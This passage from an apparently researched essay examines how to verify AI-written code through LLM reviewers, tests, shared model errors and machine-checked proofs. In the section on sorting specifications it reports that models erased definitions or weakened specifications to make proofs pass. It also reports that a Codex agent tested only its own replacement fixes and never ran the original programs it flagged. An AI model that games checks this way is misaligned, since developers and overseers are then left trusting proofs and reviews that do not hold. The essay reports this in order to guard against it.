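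The assertion experiment supports the part about confidence, since participants were equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Spinellis also infers that junior programmers are at greater risk, but the experiment found no effect of experience. Writing code by hand has never guaranteed understanding, because programmers have long copied working code that they couldn't explain.

choutos (2026), in *Stop Reading AI-Generated Code. Start Verifying It*, takes the opposite view. What matters, according to this post, is whether the developer has enough evidence that the code is correct, and reading is only one way to get it. Other ways include property tests, mutation testing and comparison with an older program. The post also recommends running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach the network or other files. A developer who does this doesn't have to search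 the billing program for a line that sends patients' names to a stranger.

This seems right about the code, but somebody still has to judge the evidence. The engineer's billing tests had a perfect mutation score even though one of them expected two units for two 8-minute services, which is wrong for Medicare. Finding that mistake requires reading the test and knowing the rule. Participants in the assertion experiment judged this kind of evidence and missed half of the errors.

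Tests do have an advantage for a developer in an unfamiliar field because it is easier to get help with them. The engineer can ask the model to list all its test cases in a table, with entries such as "8 and 8 minutes: 2 units", and show the clerk the ones that involve a billing rule.

Code is also easier to read if the reader directed how it was written, as the programmer Edward Yang argues in *Read Less, Steer More*. When junior programmers asked how to get better at reading code, Yang advised them to treat the model as a very fast typist, look at each change as it arrives, and make the model justify anything that doesn't make sense. Yang's approach works best for developers who already know what the code should look like, but the engineer could still ask why the program rounds each treatment separately.

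### A second model as the reader

A developer can also have another model review the code. A current model may have far more knowledge of medical billing than the engineer and might point out that Medicare adds up the day's minutes, but it needs the information that the bills go to Medicare. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't tell from the billing line which insurer the clinic means to bill.

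Models have become much better at checking code against a written requirement. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge functions written by people and by other models, then compared their verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted half of the wrong Java functions. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that a later group of models accepted far fewer faulty programs but rejected many that were supposed to be correct.

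*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated that study in November 2026 with six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Reviewer and programs | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java functions | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python functions | 35% | 54% |
| Five earlier models, short Python programs | 11.5% | 41.9% |
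| Six models from November 2026, short Python and Java programs | 1.0% | 3.7% |

The studies used different programs, so better models account for only part of the improvement. Corrected labels also improved the result in the last row. Farrag found that 79 of the programs labelled correct failed on valid inputs, so many of the rejections counted as false alarms were justified. Before this correction, the six models seemed to reject 10.6% of correct programs. Even with the original Python programs, labels and scoring, they rejected only 14.9%, compared with 41.9% for the earlier models.

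These figures come from models that only had to give a verdict. When Farrag also asked for an explanation and a fix, the models accepted 0.8% of the faulty programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 10 of 100 programs were faulty, the models would flag nearly all 10 and about 5 correct ones. About a third of the warnings would be false, and a developer who doesn't know the field would have to work out which ones.

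A specific explanation makes code easier to verify. One faulty program was supposed to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Claude Haiku 5.5 pointed out that for 35 and 21 the program calls itself with 14 and 21, then keeps repeating that call. The developer can run the program with 35 and 21, see that it stops with an error, and confirm that the repaired version returns 7. If a reviewer objects to a program without giving such an example, the developer can ask for one.

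Applying the suggested fix without testing it is riskier. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests. When they rejected a program that Farrag had initially classed as correct, 17.5% of the fixes failed the tests or didn't run. That share rose to 28.9% after excluding programs that later turned out to be faulty.

OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, raised false alarms even though it could run code. It caught all 157 faulty programs in one set but also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix. To find out whether a complaint is justified, someone has to run the original program on the input that supposedly breaks it.

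Review by a second model can also make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and review each other's solutions. The reviewing model couldn't run any code and had to return a final program.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
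| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The figures are the shares of problems solved correctly. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's solutions and broke 13. Claude greatly improved GPT-5.5's solutions, but having Claude write them from the start gave a slightly higher score at about half the cost. Newer models will have different scores, but a developer can still keep the original program and run the same tests on both versions before accepting any reviewer's changes.

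### What models miss in larger projects

The low error rates above apply to short functions with a clear requirement. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find bugs in whole projects. They took versions of 20 open-source projects from the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then gave the old versions to ten models and counted how many of these bugs each one found.

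Agents that had to audit an entire project at once found fewer than 1% of the known bugs. Dividing each project into small groups of files helped, but the best run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8%. A manual check of 100 entries in the list of known bugs rejected 12, far too few to explain the low rate.

A panel of four models, all among the ten tested, judged about 85% of a sample of the agents' findings to be valid, and a person who graded some of them mostly agreed. The agents found different bugs from the ones the maintainers fixed. About 19% of the agents' findings concerned local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, compared with 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing case for a supported variant, made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the fixes.

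Paina and colleagues suggest that maintainers tend to notice bugs that cause visible failures or contradict what the software is supposed to do. Noticing some of those bugs probably requires knowing how people use the program. A model can detect a wrong comparison from the code alone, but the code may not show that a clinic regularly enters two treatments on one line.

A long list of valid findings is also hard to use. The best run produced 8,285 valid findings, an average of more than 400 per project. A developer who doesn't know the field would struggle to decide which ones matter, though they could ask the agent to show how an ordinary user would encounter each bug.

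### When models make the same mistake

A second reviewer is most useful when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the writer. If two models each have a 10% chance of getting a rule wrong, and their errors are independent, both get it wrong only 1% of the time. If they learned the rule from the same faulty source, both may get it wrong 10% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share errors, especially accurate models and models from the same developer.

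Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found the same pattern in code. They had agents using models from several companies write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal that decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of these programs, 48 passed 200 initial tests. On 429 of a million further inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

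Many of the shared failures came from a mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Several agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle around (5, 0) with a radius of 5 contains them all. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake returns the wrong answer.

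A model that shares the misconception could easily approve the code. Yet a developer could find the problem by drawing these three points on paper, without knowing a formula for either circle. People make shared mistakes too. In the 1986 experiment that the task came from, 27 programmers worked separately, but their programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance.

Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion without eliminating it. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. It probably helps to choose a reviewing model from a different company and give it a published source, such as the Medicare manual, instead of relying on what it learned in training. The developer can then ask it for an input for which the code's output contradicts the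 manual.

### Whether relying on models erodes the reader's knowledge

Developers may learn less about the code they review if a model writes most of it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment for Anthropic that tested this. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who knew Python but not Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They completed two programming tasks with Trio, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz.

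Participants who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. They finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic reports that the gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why, as a reviewer must. The group without AI had run into more errors specific to Trio, and The Decoder notes that this apparently helped them understand the library.

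How people used the assistant seems to matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that participants who mostly delegated the work did worse on the quiz, while those who engaged with it kept more of what they learned. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so the second group may have been more interested in learning.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In trials with 1,222 participants that the same paper describes, AI help improved people's immediate performance but made them do worse later without it, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that people with access to AI scored higher overall on a test they took without it, and that a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among those who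 had used the assistant to explain concepts. However, participants with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores.

These experiments were short and didn't measure how well someone learns a field like medical billing over months of reviewing code. They still give the engineer a reason to ask the model to explain Medicare's rule, and then work out a few days' units by hand before looking at the program's answers.

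## Proving code correct by machine

A person or a model reading code can overlook a fault, and tests can miss it if nobody tries the right input. A machine-checked proof covers every input. Someone states exactly what the code must do, a person or a model writes a proof that it does, and a computer checks every step. The developer can then accept the code without reading it, as long as the stated requirement is right.

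Here is a simplified version of an example that Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025) use in *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* It adds up a list of numbers in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool:

```
method Total(nums: seq<int>) returns (s: int)
  ensures s == sum(nums)
{
  s := 0;
  for i := 0 to |nums|
    invariant s == sum(nums[..i])
  { s := s + nums[i]; }
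}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, and it requires the result to equal the sum of the list. The `invariant` line is a statement that must stay true throughout the loop, here that `s` is the sum of the first `i` numbers. Dafny has to establish the following:

1. Before the loop starts, `i` and `s` are both 0, and the sum of no numbers is 0.
2. If `s` is the sum of the first `i` numbers, adding the next number gives the sum of the first `i + 1`.
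3. When the loop ends, `i` is the length of the list, so `s` is the sum of the whole list.

If a model had written `s + i` instead of `s + nums[i]`, step 2 would fail and Dafny would reject the program. The developer has to read the `ensures` line and the definition of `sum`, but not the loop or the invariant, because a wrong invariant can't make Dafny accept a wrong program.

Dafny also rejects some correct programs because it can't find the proof by itself. Somebody then has to add more invariants, which takes knowledge of logic that most developers have never encountered, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Language models can now do much of this work. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this is one of the best uses for them, because it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

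### What a specification for sorting has to include

Suppose a developer asks for a sorting function and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. The computer would correctly accept a proof that the program meets the specification.

Requiring the output to have the same length as the input isn't enough either. The table shows what four programs might return for the list 3, 1, 3.

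| Output | In order | Same length | Same values, ignoring how often they occur | Same items, each equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no | no |
| 0, 0, 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1, 1, 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The complete specification takes two lines in Dafny, where `a` is the input and `b` the output:

```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
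ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The upper line requires that no item in the output is larger than a later one. The lower line requires that every item occurs as often in the output as in the input. For any list of numbers, only one output satisfies both lines, whatever method the program uses.

If the function sorts numbers, neither line takes domain knowledge, only some care. If it sorts names, the upper line does, because someone has to decide what "in order" means. Swedish puts Ö after Z, while German dictionaries treat it like O. If the function sorts a clinic's treatments by date, someone also has to know whether treatments on the same day must stay in the order the clerk entered them. The two lines don't require that order if `<=` compares only the dates.

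A specification is usually much shorter than the program, but people can still misread it, as the programmers who missed about half of the incorrect assertions did. A developer can test a specification by looking for a useless program that meets it, such as the one that returns an empty list. The developer can ask a model to look for one, and doesn't need to understand the notation to see that the program is useless.

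The developer also has to read the conditions under which the guarantee applies. If a specification restricts a sorting function to lists that are already in order, a program that does nothing will pass. Proof tools also let developers assume statements without proving them. In Lean, another language for programs and proofs, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. A single Lean command lists every such assumption behind a theorem.

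Models sometimes change the specification to make the proof easier. Shefer and colleagues found that models erased definitions or simplified the conditions they were supposed to prove, so the researchers added an automatic check that compared each result with a specification written by people. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 132 short tasks in Dafny and counted a task as solved if at least one of five runs succeeded.

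| What the model received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| A description in English and the formal specification | 82% |
| A description and the definitions of helper functions such as `sum` | 61% |
| A description only | 29% |

The model is old, and newer ones would do far better on all three. Some of the drop may come from the check, which rejected any specification that didn't imply the one in the collection. But working out what to prove was apparently much harder for the model than proving it.

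### A less familiar function

Compression is a better test of how much a developer has to know, because fewer people have thought about what it requires. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents built and proved a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, without human help. Anyone who has used a zip file could write the requirement that decompressing a compressed file must restore the original, but a program that copies the file without compressing it also meets that requirement.

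No program can shorten every file and still restore each one, so a developer can't close this gap by requiring that the compressed file always be shorter. There are 1,024 different strings of ten bits, for example, but only 1,023 shorter ones, including the empty string. If a program shortened all of the ten-bit strings, at least two would have the same compressed version, and decompression couldn't restore both. A developer who didn't know this argument might leave a model searching for days for an impossible proof. It makes more sense to prove that files get only slightly longer at worst, and to measure how much shorter ordinary files usually get.

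| Requirement | Knowledge needed to think of it |
|---|---|
| Decompression restores the original | What compression is for |
| The output is never much longer than the input | That no method can shorten every file |
| Other programs can read the compressed file | That the format has a published standard, and what it requires |
| A malicious file can't use up the computer's memory | That a small file can expand to about a thousand times its size |

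The knowledge in the last two rows is public, and a model probably has it. The developer can ask the model for it without knowing how compression works, but has to think to ask about other programs and attackers.

The proofs for lean-zip, the Lean version, held up well in testing. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes results in which the program ran 105 million times with no memory errors in the code generated from Lean. The tests also found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs rely on. The other allowed a denial-of-service attack, which makes a program crash or stop responding.

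### Faults outside the proof

CompCert, a C compiler from 2005, is one of the best-known programs with a machine-checked proof. The proof guarantees that the compiled program behaves like the original. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Rocq, formerly called Coq.

The group behind Csmith, the generator of random C programs, tested CompCert along with ten other compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, report that one version compiled this function wrongly:

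```
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1. CompCert's version returned 0. As in Claude's compiler, the cause may be a mix-up between number types, which here would turn −1 into 4,294,967,295. The fault and five others like it were in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. The front end reads the C program and translates it into CompCert's internal form.

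Two other failures occurred because the proof relied on a formal description of the PowerPC processor that left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The instruction could hold numbers down to −32,768, but CompCert put −44,432 there. The proof was valid for a processor without the limit, but the real processor has it. The program that turns the instructions into machine code reported an error.

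Csmith found no miscompilations in the part of CompCert that optimises programs, which the proof covered, but it found some in the same part of every other compiler. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find any miscompilations, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time looking for them. By then, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of their reports.

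This suggests how a developer who doesn't know compilers could divide the work between proof and testing. The list of unproved parts shows where to concentrate the tests, and running Csmith on them takes no knowledge of how the proof works. But the developer needs that list, and announcements may make it unclear which parts were proved. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The system's makers had announced a project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips". Gunton explains that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

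A proof may also be about a model of the program rather than the program itself. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe an existing code library in Lean, which led to 16 proposed changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, call this an excellent way to find bugs. It doesn't establish that the library is correct, because a proof about the Lean description may not hold for the code if the two differ.

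### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proving code correct used to take far too much work for most software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) also reports that Claude found bugs along the way that had escaped detection for years. The work took a few weeks, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how it went:

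1. The team started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test is a small program that passes an input to a library.
2. They compiled the tests into programs for RISC-V, a family of processors.
3. For each program, they stated that it exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
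4. Claude wrote proofs of 239 such statements, and Rocq checked them.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could never try a noticeable fraction of them. Nobody has to read the proofs, because Rocq has checked them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts them at a billion lines, which would take more than 30 years to read at one line per second.

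Because the proof is about the compiled program, it also doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. A compiler fault that could crash the program would have made the proof fail. The developer still has to trust Rocq and the formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux. The guarantee covers only programs compiled for RISC-V that do one thing at a time with a fixed amount of memory. Someone who compiles the same library for a different processor has strong evidence that it won't crash, but not a proof. Claude also had to fix bugs in some libraries before the proof could succeed, so the guarantee may not apply to the copy a developer already has.

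The comparison with seL4 makes the new project look slightly better than it is, because the proofs guarantee different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show mainly that the tested functions don't crash. An image library could meet that second requirement and still produce wrong output, such as a black image for every photograph.

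Yet the project could cover so many libraries in large part because it checked that code does not crash. That requirement is the same for a font as for a video, so nobody had to write down what either should look like. The people who wrote the fuzz tests had already decided which functions to call and how, and had sometimes added assertions about the results, so the project could reuse their knowledge of 123 different libraries.

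### Programmers working with a proof tool

A proof tool can show that code is wrong, but developers still have to repair it. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 25 volunteers had up to two hours to fix nine faulty programs in the language Eiffel. Each program came with a formal specification, and after each attempt participants could use the tool AutoProof to check whether the program met it. Ten participants could also ask GPT-4o mini for help, while the other 15 had no AI.

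The group without AI solved more tasks, and nobody with AI solved the hardest one, a search for the first occurrence of a number in a sorted list. But among people with less than about five years of programming experience, those with AI did much better than those without it, while among more experienced people, those without it did somewhat better. People who knew Eiffel well may also have benefited from AI, but Huang and colleagues found that result less clear.

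Inexperienced participants with access to the model sent it an average of 25 requests and used its output 10 times. Experienced ones sent about 5 and used the output about once. Some participants got stuck in a loop where the model suggested a plausible repair, AutoProof rejected it, and they asked for another without understanding why the first had failed. The most successful participants gave the model the code and AutoProof's error messages, then applied only the changes that made sense to them.

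Huang and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from such a small sample. Four volunteers assigned to the AI group never took part, which left it smaller, and GPT-4o mini was a weak model even then. A current agent can run the proof tool itself and might solve all nine tasks alone. The experiment also provides little evidence about domain knowledge, since the tasks involved topics such as absolute values and prime numbers, and the participants didn't have to write the specifications.

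In one task, a program for a 24-hour clock allowed users to set the hour to 24, but its specification elsewhere required every hour to be below 24. AutoProof could detect the contradiction. If both places had allowed 24, AutoProof would have found no contradiction, and only a person who knows that the hours stop at 23 would have noticed the error. A developer can easily spot this error in a clock program but would probably miss a similar one in a formula for kidney function.

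AutoProof also can't identify whether the code or the specification is wrong when the two contradict each other. Some participants assumed too early that the fault was in the specification, which misdirected the model. In an unfamiliar field, a developer might mistakenly change a correct specification to match faulty code, and the proof would then succeed.

### Whether most software can have a specification

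Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued in a 2026 essay that proof should become the normal way to verify software as AI writes more of it. People can't review code as fast as models write it, but a small, well-studied program can check a proof of any length. De Moura points to lean-zip as evidence that models can already write such proofs for real software. Kleppmann prefers AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

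Keles is also optimistic about proofs but thinks that much software has no single definition of "correct". He compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, whose job engineers can define precisely. A user interface is like the seat, which has guidelines and depends on taste but has no formula. A developer can prove specific properties of such a program, such as that a button never deletes a file without confirmation, but not that the whole program is correct. Keles would therefore like people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

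He also points out that almost anyone, including a developer working outside their field, can check a claimed bug by running the program on the input said to cause it. Checking a claim that a program has no bugs takes much more skill, because one has to examine the definitions and assumptions behind the proof.

For the part of software that does have a precise definition, the value of a proof seems to depend on how much simpler the specification is than the code. Two lines are enough to specify sorting, however complicated the sorting method is. Shefer and colleagues left some tasks out of their collection because the specification would have repeated the program. The billing function is like that:

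```
ensures units == (sum(minutes) + 7) / 15
```

This line states Medicare's rule, and apart from the notation it is also the correct program, so an engineer who can write it hardly needs the proof. But an engineer who thinks the midpoint rule applies would specify that units are counted separately for each treatment, and the computer would prove the overbilling program correct. The clerk could still prevent this by judging the billing for a few example days before anyone writes the specification.
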